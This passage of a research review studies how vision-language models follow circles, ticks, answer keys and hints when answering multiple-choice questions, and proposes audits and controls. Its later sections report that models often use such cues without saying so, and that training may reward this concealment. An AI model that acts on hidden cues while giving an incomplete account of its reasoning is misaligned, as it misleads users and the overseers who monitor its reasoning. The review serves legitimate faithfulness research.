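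Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool is the best example for such a search to follow. CommonPool has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from pages that Common Crawl saved between 2014 and 2022. Hong and colleagues searched it for personal information and found credit card and passport numbers, among other things. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés.

Those 136,000 résumés are again only about 0.001% of the collection. Marked worksheets could be just as rare and still give a model plenty of examples to learn from. This audit looked for a specific type of document and stated its estimate for the whole collection as a minimum, and both practices would work well for worksheets.

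### How to count marked pages

An auditor first has to decide what to count. Counting documents would give a 200-page textbook with every answer printed in red the same weight as a one-page quiz. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) deals with this kind of bias in statistics about PDFs from the web. For testing the hypothesis, the most useful unit is the marked question, weighted by how often it appears in training. The weights matter because developers rarely use web data unchanged. The Qwen Team, for instance, took 300,000 PDFs of each of ten types, regardless of how common each type was in Common Crawl.

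Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut files off after one mebibyte, or about a million bytes. A scan of several pages can be larger than that, so older crawls probably cut many scanned worksheets short and left small digital PDFs intact. An auditor could start with SafeDocs, a public collection of complete PDFs from a 2021 crawl.

The simplest method is to look at a random sample of images. If the true share of marked pages is p, the chance of finding none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so finding none gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

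| Random images checked, none marked | Upper bound on the share | Marked pages this still allows in CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12.8 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.28 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 128,000 |

The last row matches the rate of annotated photographs in YFCC15M, and CLIP apparently learned from those. So even finding no marked pages in a sample of 300,000 images wouldn't show that they are too rare to matter. If the true share were 0.001%, auditors would have to look at about 10 million random images to find 100 marked pages.

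A classifier makes the search practical but also makes errors, so people have to check both what it selects and what it rejects. In the red-circle study, fewer than 1% of the 10,000 highest-scoring photographs had annotations. If the Oxford researchers had also checked 10,000 random photographs from the 5.99 million they never looked at, and found no annotations, then by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 1,800 more annotated photographs, compared with the 70 they found. Sampling heavily among images that score just below the cut-off and lightly among the rest would be more efficient.

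Small error rates also produce many errors in a collection this large. CommonPool's curators blurred faces using a detector that found about 91% of them in their evaluation, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

Existing collections supply only some of the examples needed to train a worksheet classifier. *Multimodal examination answer data* (2026) describes 485 scanned exam answers from 415 students, with crossed-out text, corrections and arrows. These would help a classifier recognise handwriting on exam pages. But they come from courses such as machine learning and database systems, so a classifier trained only on them might miss a primary-school worksheet with a single tick.

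Auditors who find marked pages need to record who made each mark and, separately, whether the marked answer is right. *The Achievement of Higher Flexibility in Multiple Choice-based Tests Using Image Classification* (2017) is a good example of how to label the answers. It covers six real multiple-choice exams, in which seven volunteers labelled every answer box as confirmed, crossed out or empty. The correct answers are listed separately in the data. Labels like these make it possible to calculate how often pupils' marks are right without counting crossed-out answers as chosen.

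The people who work out the correct answers should do so with the marks painted out, because the marks may sway them. Auditors should be even more careful about using a vision-language model for this job. If the model tends to choose marked answers, it will label them correct, and the audit will seem to confirm the hypothesis because of the tendency under investigation. If the marked answer turned out to be correct in 80% of 400 questions, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, or wider if many of the questions came from the same pupils.

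Auditors also need the text paired with each image in training, which is often not the original web text. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) audited rewritten captions for images from DataComp, LAION and other public collections. They cut each caption to its first 64 words, had a model split it into separate claims, and asked two models from different families whether the image supported each claim. They used about 5,000 images per set of captions, and human annotators checked some of the results. A worksheet audit could use the same procedure to check whether a caption states an answer and whether that answer is the marked one. It should drop the 64-word limit, though, because the captions that Oh and colleagues wrote themselves averaged more than 160 words, and a remark about a circled answer could easily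 come after the cut.

An audit of public corpora would leave out private exercise collections, where marked pages are probably most concentrated. Only the developers can examine those collections, but a first check would take little effort. If ByteDance checked 3,000 random exercises and found no marks, it could conclude that at most about 100,000 of its 100 million K-12 exercises have them.

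## Tests in which one option is marked before the model sees it

Of the tests for mark-following in finished models, Lim and Lee's, from 2024, is still the closest to a marked worksheet.

Lim and Lee turned multiple-choice questions into images and gave a model several versions of each question, one with no option marked and one for each option with that option marked. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in subjects from law to physics, and Social IQa, a benchmark of three-option questions about everyday social situations. For MMLU, they either filled in the bubble beside an option and coloured its text, or only doubled the size of its text. For Social IQa, they used either a filled bubble with yellow highlighting or the web-page layout with its pale blue highlight.

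The main results on MMLU were:

| Model | Rise in choosing the marked option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 to 45 points | Fell from 73% to as low as 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 to 24 points | Rose or fell slightly, depending on the option |
| Claude Haiku | 4 to 21 points | Fell by 0 to 7 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No significant change | Stayed at about 50% |

Accuracy understates how much the marks affected answers. A model that follows a mark on C gains on questions where C is correct and loses on others, so GPT-4o-mini's answers could shift by up to 24 points while its accuracy barely changed.

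The accuracy gap would be more informative. Lim and Lee didn't report it, but their figures allow a rough estimate for Gemini. With a mark on C, Gemini chose C about 70% of the time and was right about 50% of the time. Suppose C was correct on a quarter of the questions, and Gemini's accuracy on those was *a*. On the rest, it was right (0.50 − 0.25*a*)/0.75 of the time and wrongly chose C (0.70 − 0.25*a*)/0.75 of the time. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so *a* must be at least 0.90. The accuracy gap between the two groups of questions was therefore between 53 points (if *a* is 0.90) and 67 points (if *a* is 1). Both inputs are rounded, though. If Gemini really chose C 65% of the time, the gap could have been as small as 40 points.

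On Social IQa, Claude Haiku's answers stayed fairly steady with the web-style highlight, as they had on MMLU, but shifted sharply with yellow highlighting. It chose B up to 65 points more often when B was marked, and it always chose C when C was marked. Gemini often followed the marks in both layouts, and GPT-4o-mini was again in between.

Lim and Lee also looked at the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA gave to each answer letter. On average, the marked option gained the most probability on both benchmarks and with every style of marking. These probabilities can show a shift towards the marked option that is too small to change the model's answer.

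### Weak points in the experiment

The bubble and the colour always changed together, which is the most serious problem for the worksheet hypothesis. A filled bubble means that someone chose the option, while coloured text mainly makes it stand out. If a model shifts towards an option that has both, we can't tell which one caused the shift.

*Visual Authority Drift* (2026) has a design that would fix this. It studies AI agents that click through permission dialogs, with separate conditions for making an option prominent, selecting it in advance, and doing both. A worksheet test would need four versions of each question: unmarked, with coloured text only, with a filled bubble only, and with both.

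Lim and Lee also give little detail about how many questions each figure is based on, which matters most for the small shifts. If one answer in five differed between the neutral and marked versions, the margin of error would be about nine points with 100 questions and about three with 1,000. Claude Haiku's smallest shift, of four points, could therefore be noise with 100 questions but probably not with 1,000. Gemini's shifts are too large for this to matter much.

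Some rows in the table of responses don't add up to 100%, perhaps because the models sometimes gave no usable answer. If that happened more often on marked pages, part of the lost accuracy would come from confusion rather than from following the mark. The text also gives Haiku's largest shift on MMLU as 20 points, but the table has one of 21. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be less confident in the smaller numbers.

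The abstract describes the questions as ones that the models had first answered correctly. But without any mark, Gemini's accuracy was 73% and LLaVA's was about 50%, so the main figures must include questions that the models first got wrong. Switching to a wrong marked option lowers a model's accuracy only if its original answer was correct, so results for the two groups of questions should be reported separately.

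LLaVA's steadiness is also hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the marks or failed to detect them. Lim and Lee could have checked by asking it which option was marked.

The larger effect of marks on C and D appeared across the models. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found balanced choices on easy questions, but on hard ones some models chose a particular letter, such as A or C, more often. Such a preference doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it would already be present in the neutral answers. The mark and the preference would have to reinforce each other. Reordering the answers so that each one appears under every letter would show whether they do.

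Lim and Lee first called the effect "visual sycophancy" and later renamed it "agreeableness bias". The change makes sense, since nothing in the images shows that the user made the mark. But "agreeableness" still implies that the model is agreeing with someone, and their definition covers plain emphasis as well as signs of what the user wants. "Mark-following" is a better name for what they measured because it doesn't assume a cause.

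### What the different formats suggest

Doubling the type size makes an option stand out, but people don't mark worksheet answers that way. If models had learned from marked pages that marked answers are right, a filled bubble should have a stronger effect than equally conspicuous large type. Lim and Lee didn't match the two for conspicuousness, but the emphasised option gained the most probability in every style, so emphasis alone probably accounts for some of the effect.

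The web-style layout was the one Lim and Lee expected to be common in training data. If a layout's effect depended on its familiarity, this one should have had a strong effect, but Claude Haiku reacted far more to yellow highlighting.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Yellow is more conspicuous than pale blue, and a filled bubble beside highlighted text resembles an annotated answer sheet. A pale blue highlight on a quiz site often shows only what a visitor has clicked, before the site has checked the answer. A model that had learned how reliable each kind of mark is might give less weight to the blue highlight.

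The differences between models can also support either side, so I don't think the spread between formats favours the hypothesis over its rivals. Haiku reacted very differently to the two Social IQa layouts, but GPT-4o-mini didn't. If a mark worked only by standing out, one might expect the same formats to be strongest for every model. Different training data could have taught the two models different things about highlights, or their image encoders could register pale blue differently.

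### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Lim and Lee's experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. All four models they tested are long out of date, so the 2024 percentages are not a guide to current models. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 come fairly close, and one of them also tests whether it matters who gave the answer, which Lim and Lee did not test.

For *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) wrote 60 practical dilemmas with help from a language model, each with two defensible answers. Dessai first asked each model every question five times without any cues, and kept a question for that model only if it chose the same answer at least four times. The later images included a student's answer, and some also had a card with a second answer. The card's heading varied, but its position, style and the rest of its wording did not. Every prompt told the model to solve the question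 independently and ignore any student answers, highlights, grading marks, reviews or answer keys in the image.

The table shows the share of responses in which each model switched to the answer it had not preferred, on the 45 questions where all three models had a stable preference.

| In the image | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student gives the preferred answer | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
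| Student gives the other answer | 4.4% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Card headed "Alternative answer" | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Card for a peer review | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Card for a teacher review | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Card for an official answer key | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% | 24.9% |

In every condition with a card, the student's answer was still the one the model preferred. The official key led models to switch in a quarter of cases, despite the conflicting student answer on the same page and an instruction to ignore both. Switching was 19.5 points more common with the official key than with the plain "Alternative answer" card (95% interval about 14 to 26). The increase for a peer review was too small to distinguish from zero.

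Standing out can't explain these differences, because the cards looked the same apart from their headings. The pattern also resembles the ideal predictor in the earlier worked example, which trusts answer keys completely and student work much less. A model trained on many marked pages might well behave this way, but so might any model that knows what "official answer key" means. Yao and colleagues found that text models give more weight to some sources than to others before any training on images.

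*GradeTrap* has other limitations. Its cues are written answers under a heading, not circles or ticks. Its questions have no single right answer, so an official key is a reasonable guide to what the examiner wanted, although the instruction to ignore the key makes relying on it much less reasonable. It also has no condition without that instruction, so we can't tell how much the instruction helped. In a smaller, informal test on questions with objectively correct answers, Dessai found cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a wrong answer that the image attributed to an authority, but doesn't report how many.

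The other study uses questions with right answers and puts the marks in the image itself. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked four small open models about the colours of drawn polygons and of recoloured objects in photographs, then marked a wrong option as correct. The next table shows how often each model switched to the marked option on questions it had answered correctly without marks.

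| Model | Polygons | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 19 of 68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 0 of 45 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 12 of 41 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 26 |

So mark-following persisted after 2024, at least in small models, but it isn't universal. Qwen3.5 followed the marks on 17% of the polygon questions and on none of the photographs. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model from the same developer, followed them on 88% and 28%. The two models differ in size and in many aspects of their training, so the comparison can't show why the newer one was more resistant.

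Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL with the right answer marked. On all 100 polygon questions, including those it originally got wrong, it scored 50% without marks, 91% with the right answer marked and 4% with a wrong answer marked. The 87-point gap between the two marked conditions is larger than any plausible value for Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024.

Every model followed marks less on photographs than on polygons. This fits the earlier calculation, which implies that a confident model should change its answer less. Qwen2.5-VL could identify the colours in only half of the polygon questions, so some of its correct answers there were probably guesses that a mark could easily change.

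For more recent commercial models, the study reports only results in which a written hint accompanied the marks. On polygons, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer on 12 of 34 questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 15 of 36 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 20 of 42. On photographs, GPT-6 Luna never chose it and Haiku chose it on 2 of 49 questions. A third task asked which of two pictures was more similar to another, or closer to it in style. GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer on 19 of 22 of these questions and Haiku on 19 of 21. With only two options, a model that is guessing gets about half the questions right, so these samples too may include many questions whose answers the models didn't know.

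In another condition, a written hint attributed the wrong answer to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect. Qwen2.5-VL still chose that answer on 43 of 49 polygon questions, the same number as in the comparison condition. If sycophancy were the cause, this hint should have had less effect. But the test used only one small model and a written hint, so it would be worth repeating with a circled answer on a worksheet.

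### Marks that stand out without endorsing anything

Other experiments have made part of an image more conspicuous without suggesting that it is right. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) faded the text in images except for a single word or phrase in strong black, which was either the answer to the question or a decoy. When the decoy stayed black, some models became more likely to give it as their answer. A dark circle on a washed-out scan might have a similar effect. However, several of the models could hardly read the images at all, and only Qwen2-VL-7B clearly benefited when the right answer was emphasized.

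In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions with no right answer. They told the models to choose at random between equivalent options and repeated each question 50 times. In one test, they lined up four identical roses and blurred the edge of the third very slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose 44 times out of 50 in English and all 50 times in Chinese. GPT 5.1 chose it 25 times in English, and Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.6 mostly chose the second rose.

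This result looks like strong evidence that tiny visual differences can steer a model, but the blurred rose's position may explain part of it. When Zheng and colleagues gave models four blank options, most favoured C, the third. Separating the two effects would have required blurring each rose in turn.

Their other tests suggest that what a mark means matters more than how much it stands out. In a three-by-three grid with the top-left cell filled in black, the models tended to choose cells near the centre, although Grok 4 Fast chose the black one 48 times out of 50 in Chinese. Preselecting an option had a fairly weak effect. When an option was labelled "Recommended", every model almost always chose it.

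I don't think the weak effects of a black cell and a default selection count against the worksheet hypothesis, even though both are quite similar to a filled bubble. Having learned that marked answers are usually correct gives neither a person nor a model a reason to choose the marked cell when asked to pick one at random. These tests are better suited to measuring how eye-catching a mark is when there is no correct answer.

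### Controls that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would start with ordinary worksheet questions, mark right and wrong answers equally often, and then change one thing at a time. The table lists the changes that would best distinguish between the explanations, and the result expected under each explanation.

| Change | Mark draws attention | Model wants to please the user | Habit of accepting supplied answers, learned from text | Habit learned from marked pages |
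|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow pointing at a blank area | Slightly lower accuracy | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cross instead of a tick | Chosen about as often | Chosen less | Chosen less | Chosen less |
| Note that an earlier student made the mark | No change | Much weaker effect | Somewhat weaker effect | Little change |
| Mark described in words, with no image | No effect | Same effect | Same effect | Weaker effect |
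| Unfamiliar mark, with a key explaining it | Same effect | Same effect | Same effect | Weaker effect |

The arrow in the margin is a control, because any stray ink might make a page harder to read and lower a model's accuracy. If the arrow lowers accuracy as much as a circle around a wrong answer does, then the circle's meaning has little to do with the drop.

Replacing the tick with a cross keeps most of the ink and reverses the usual meaning. Both signs can mean other things, so the control is imperfect. A line through the whole option would be less ambiguous. Experimenters could also put the same tick on a Finnish page and an English page. A model that had learned the local conventions from real schoolwork should treat the two differently, which would be hard to explain by attention alone.

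The note about the student needs variants in which the prompt attributes the same circle to the user, a student, a teacher or a computer program that circles options at random. The random program is probably the most useful, since its circles contain no information about the answer and represent nobody's opinion. If models still choose the circled option, either the circle draws their attention or they have a habit of choosing marked answers that the note doesn't change.

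None of those three changes deals well with the strongest rival explanation, which is that the language model already had a general tendency to accept supplied answers before it was trained on images. To test this, experimenters could type out the question, add that someone has circled C, and give the text to the same model without an image. If the typed version changes answers as much as the picture does, the effect can be explained without supposing that the model learned anything from scanned pages. Comparing with the original language model would be better still, where developers have released it.

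The most specific test of the hypothesis would compare a familiar mark with an unfamiliar one. One version of the worksheet might have a pencil ring around C and another a dotted purple hexagon, with a key at the bottom of both pages explaining that the shape shows the answer someone chose. The hexagon would have to be as noticeable as the ring, which a random-choice task like Zheng and colleagues' could establish beforehand. If models still chose the ringed answer more often, the most likely reason would be that they had seen such marks in training. Existing studies have tried many other cues, including the thickness of a bounding box in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), but apparently none has tried an unfamiliar mark.

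In all these tests, experimenters should separately ask the model which option has the mark. Otherwise, a model that can't see pencil marks will look like one that sees them but isn't influenced by them.

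## Marks in text, and whether models say they used them

Answer marks also exist in plain text. Teachers can write a quiz for the exam software Respondus as a text file, using the layout in *Standard Format for Importing Questions to Respondus*, which puts an asterisk before the letter of the correct option. Other files have "(correct)" after the right option. Research papers contain such marks too. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes a sample question with "(answer)" printed after option C.

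Marks like these nearly always indicate the correct answer, because people type them to record it. A language model trained on enough of these files could learn from text the same shortcut that, under the hypothesis, vision-language models learn from scans. This complicates the main rival explanation, which is that a vision-language model inherits its tendency to accept supplied answers from the language model it was built on. If part of that tendency came from marked quiz files, the rival explanation is partly the same hypothesis applied to text.

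Marks in text are also easier to study. An asterisk can't be too faint to see, and experimenters can move it to another option without changing anything else on the page. Most of the research on text has also asked whether models report using such cues. If a model writes "C is marked as correct, so I'll choose C", the user can at least see that the mark influenced the answer. The usual measure is the articulation rate, which is the share of answers changed by a cue where the written reasoning says the cue was used.

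### Squares, tags and patterns

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models such as GPT-3.5 prompts with several solved examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions. Their step-by-step reasoning justified the choice on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern.

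In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) began their prompt with easy questions that had a black square beside the right option. They then asked a question from MMLU with a square beside an option that could be wrong. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. They also tried a white square, because an earlier dataset with black squares might have been in the models' training data.

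The table shows how often models that had originally chosen another option switched to the marked one, and how often they then attributed the switch to the square in their reasoning.

| Model | Switched to black square | Said so | Switched to white square | Said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25.2% | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35.0% | 14.4% | 31.7% |
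| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.9% | 0.6% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% | 22.0% | 3.1% |

A neutral phrase at the start of the prompt changed only 1% to 4% of answers, so the squares had a real effect. The reasoning models followed the squares about as often as most of the other models did. Their responses acknowledged this influence more often, but usually still left it out.

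The examples in the prompt had just taught the models that the square marks the right answer, so these switching rates don't measure a habit learned in training. In one case, Gemini's own calculation favoured another option, but it reasoned that "I need to select the option marked with the black square", which is a fair reading of the prompt. In another, DeepSeek-R1 described the square as "the user's note", which is closer to sycophancy.

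The examples taught the meanings of both squares equally well, yet the black square changed more answers in nine of the ten models tested. The models may already have associated a filled box with a chosen answer and an empty box with an unchosen one. But the black square might also have been more familiar from the earlier dataset, or might stand out more.

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models don't mention using the cue because of how developers train them. Reward models, which score responses during training, often judge the whole response and not just the final answer, and may give a lower score to a response that mentions copying. To test this, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that reached the same answer, where only one mentioned using the cue. When the cue was black squares, GPT-4o preferred the response that didn't mention it in 86% of Gemini's pairs and 95% of QwQ's.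 This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that developers use.

Anthropic's study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), used six kinds of hint, including visual patterns and metadata that contained an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in that study 25% of the time overall, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The Anthropic researchers also found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time. So reinforcement learning might make models more open in general, while training that happens to reward copying might teach them to copy without saying so. Training on exercises with correct marks could do the same.

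Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions each, or 5,976 runs per type of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and there were no solved examples in the prompt to teach the models what they meant. The three that come closest to marks, patterns or answer metadata had very different effects:

| Hint | Answers changed | Share of runs | Articulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
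| Wrong answer moved to first place | 186 | 3% | Not measured |
| Wrong answer in a tag labelled "answer_key" | 1,531 | 26% | 70% |
| Sentence giving the wrong answer as the one in the grading key | 2,829 | 47% | 78% |

In Chua and Evans's test, moving the answer changed about as many answers as a neutral phrase did. The answer-key tag changed about a quarter of them, so these models had learned before the test to give weight to something with that label. This is unsurprising because the label is explicit, whereas a model has to infer what a pencil circle means. The metadata hint in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also includes a success rate of 89% and a claim of peer review, so a model that follows it might be responding to either of those and not to the answer tag.

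How often models say they used a hint depends on how the hint is worded and how their responses are judged. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. When the hint was an answer-key tag, Young's two methods of judging the same responses gave rates of 70% and 60%.

Whether users find out that a model used a hint also depends on which text they see. In a rough keyword count across all the text hints, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a pupil who reads only the final answer would rarely find out that the model had used an answer key.

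### The same test with images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested text marks and image cues in one experiment. They took 100 questions about depth from CV-Bench, a test of visual perception. Each question shows a photograph with boxes around two objects, and the model must pick the object closer to the camera. They chose these questions partly because they are hard for models, and balanced them so that correct answers were split evenly between the two letters and between the two sides of the picture.

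They made two versions of every question for each cue, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong one. The cues came in matching kinds:

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A similar hint written on the picture |
| Emphasis | Asterisks around an option's letter | A thicker box around an object |
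| Position | The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

They tested 12 models with no solved examples, with 25 ordinary examples, and with 25 examples in which the cue always favoured the right answer. Some of the open models did poorly with several images at once, so they weren't tested on the image cues with examples.

Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between the two versions and used McNemar's test to check that it wasn't just noise. The test looks only at the questions where the two versions gave different results. If *a* is the number of questions the model got right only with the helpful cue, and *b* is the number it got right only with the misleading cue, the test statistic is

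χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b).

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05, the threshold they used. Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* is 15 and *b* is 5 on a set of 100 questions. The gap is 10 points, and χ² is (15 − 5)²/(15 + 5) = 5, which is significant. If *a* were 30 and *b* were 20, the gap would still be 10 points, but χ² would be 2, which is not significant. When a model changes its answers often in both directions, the gap must be bigger to show that the cue matters.

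Many of the gaps were significant without any examples in the prompt, and others were significant with ordinary examples. Examples that favoured the cue widened the gaps for the models trained by reinforcement learning but had no statistically detectable effect on the others. So most of these models already tended to follow cues before the test.

GPT-4.1 then classified the models' reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or did not mention it. In the conditions with examples, the four models trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) acknowledged relying on cues much more often than the other eight, and also had smaller gaps. The other models' articulation rate was effectively zero, however large the gap. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to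 prompt Gemini to write its reasoning out. The figures for o4-mini and Gemini are therefore probably somewhat too low.

Even the more open models mentioned image cues less than text cues. The models mentioned stated hints more often than asterisks, and almost never mentioned a thicker box or an object's position. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to rely on. A hint is a plausible reason for an answer, unlike the thickness of a box. If so, models should mention a circled answer at a rate somewhere in between, because it looks like evidence but the user asked for a solution.

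Sometimes the reasoning supported the right answer, but the model then switched to a wrong one. In one example, the model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so a careful reader could treat them as a warning sign even when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue. They were less common with image cues, where a warning would be most useful.

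Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran a text-only version, in which solved examples had an asterisk after each correct option. Reasoning models disclosed their use of the asterisk more often than ordinary models did, but less often than they disclosed their use of cultural references or loaded wording. When the correct answer in the examples was always the first option, as in Turpin and colleagues' test, neither type of model mentioned the pattern often.

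### What a gap without examples can show

If a model follows asterisks when nothing in the prompt has taught it to, it must have learned to do so in training. That rules out the simplest objection to the black-square experiment, but it doesn't show which of several possible parts of training was responsible.

Besides quiz files, models may have learned from asterisks in Markdown, a common way of formatting text in which asterisks make words italic or bold. The model may simply treat an option between asterisks as emphasised. Chatbots also tend to put their final answer in bold, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones. A model could therefore have seen asterisks around correct answers many times without ever seeing a quiz file or a scanned worksheet.

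The other cues point to different causes. "According to me" invites sycophancy. A thicker box doesn't conventionally indicate anything about the answer, so if it changes a model's choice, attention is the more likely explanation. The depth questions were hard for the models, and according to the earlier worked example, cues should influence a model most when it is unsure. The gaps might therefore be much smaller on ordinary school questions.

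Balasubramanian and colleagues say they ran no controlled experiment with biased training data. The closest they came was testing models on photographs with built-in associations. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is more common among women.

| Test, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy when the association holds | Accuracy when it fails | Articulation rate |
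|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 98% | 75% | 88% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | 92% | 82% | 0% |

The two accuracy columns use different photographs, so differences in difficulty could explain part of each gap. But only QVQ, at 1%, ever reported that gender had influenced its answer about hair. All 12 models often reported that the background had influenced their answer about the bird, including the ordinary models that never mentioned cues on the depth questions. The models can evidently report what influenced them, but whether they do depends on the cue.

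The origin of such a habit is easier to study in text than in images. The developers of the OLMo models publish their training data as well as the finished models, so researchers could use a simple pattern search, instead of an image classifier, to find lettered options with an asterisk or "(correct)" beside one of them. They could then train two small models, one on data with those marks and one on data without them, and compare the accuracy gaps. A clear difference would show that marked quiz files can create the habit in text. It would also make it much more credible that scanned worksheets can create the habit, though it wouldn't show that they do.

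### Disclosure in newer models

Several studies from 2026 have looked at disclosure again, and the newest models are still inconsistent. Besides the switching rates covered earlier, Rahimiakbar and colleagues recorded whether each model's reasoning mentioned the marks in the image. They counted any mention, which is a looser standard than the articulation rate. When the image marks were the only cue, the results for answers that followed them were:

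| Model | Polygons: mentioned the mark | Photographs: mentioned the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 of 44 | 0 of 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 of 8 | None followed |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemma3-4B | 8 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

InternVL did mention the marks in images, in most of its wrong answers about polygons but in none of those about photographs. This may be because photographs contain more to write about, or because the marks are less obvious in them. Nobody separately asked the models which option was marked, so some may have been unable to identify the mark even if it influenced them.

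A model's mention of a cue can also be misleading. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint to the image marks, Qwen2.5-VL chose the endorsed wrong answer on 49 of 50 polygon questions, up from 44 with the marks alone. Its reasoning mentioned at least one of the cues in 43 of those 49 cases. Mistakes that mentioned neither cue therefore fell from 40 to 6, and counting only those would make the model look much better even though it was wrong more often. In 35 of the 49 cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but not the marks. Someone reading it would have blamed the hint, although the marks alone had misled the model almost as often on the same questions.

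This preference for explicit cues also appears in text. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that all 15 open models tested were more likely to report tailoring an answer to a user's preference when the prompt stated it explicitly than when the models had to infer it.

The commercial models were given both the marks and a written hint, and how often they mentioned either cue varied with the model and the task. On the picture-comparison questions, GPT-6 Luna mentioned neither cue in any of its 19 mistakes, while Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned a cue in 15 of its 19. On the polygon questions, GPT-6 Luna mentioned a cue in 6 of its 12 mistakes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in all 20 of its mistakes.

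Putting a cue in the image can also make it more effective. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen models mathematics problems presented entirely as images. One hint was a line of debugging output containing a wrong answer. As text, it had too little effect on most of the models to analyse, but it did have an effect when the researchers wrote it on the image. This may be because the hint then appeared alongside the problem, as an answer mark does on a worksheet. More obvious hints worked about equally well as text and on the image.

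Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tracked the probability of each answer as the models reasoned. Across 18 models, the eventual answer was often the most probable one before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. If a mark has already made the marked option the most probable by then, the reasoning that follows may only justify that option.

Models also leave ordinary visual evidence out of their reasoning, so an unmentioned circle isn't a sign that a model is hiding something. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of images that differ by a single object. Eight open models sometimes didn't mention the object in their reasoning even when removing it changed their prediction a lot, and sometimes mentioned it when removing it made little difference.

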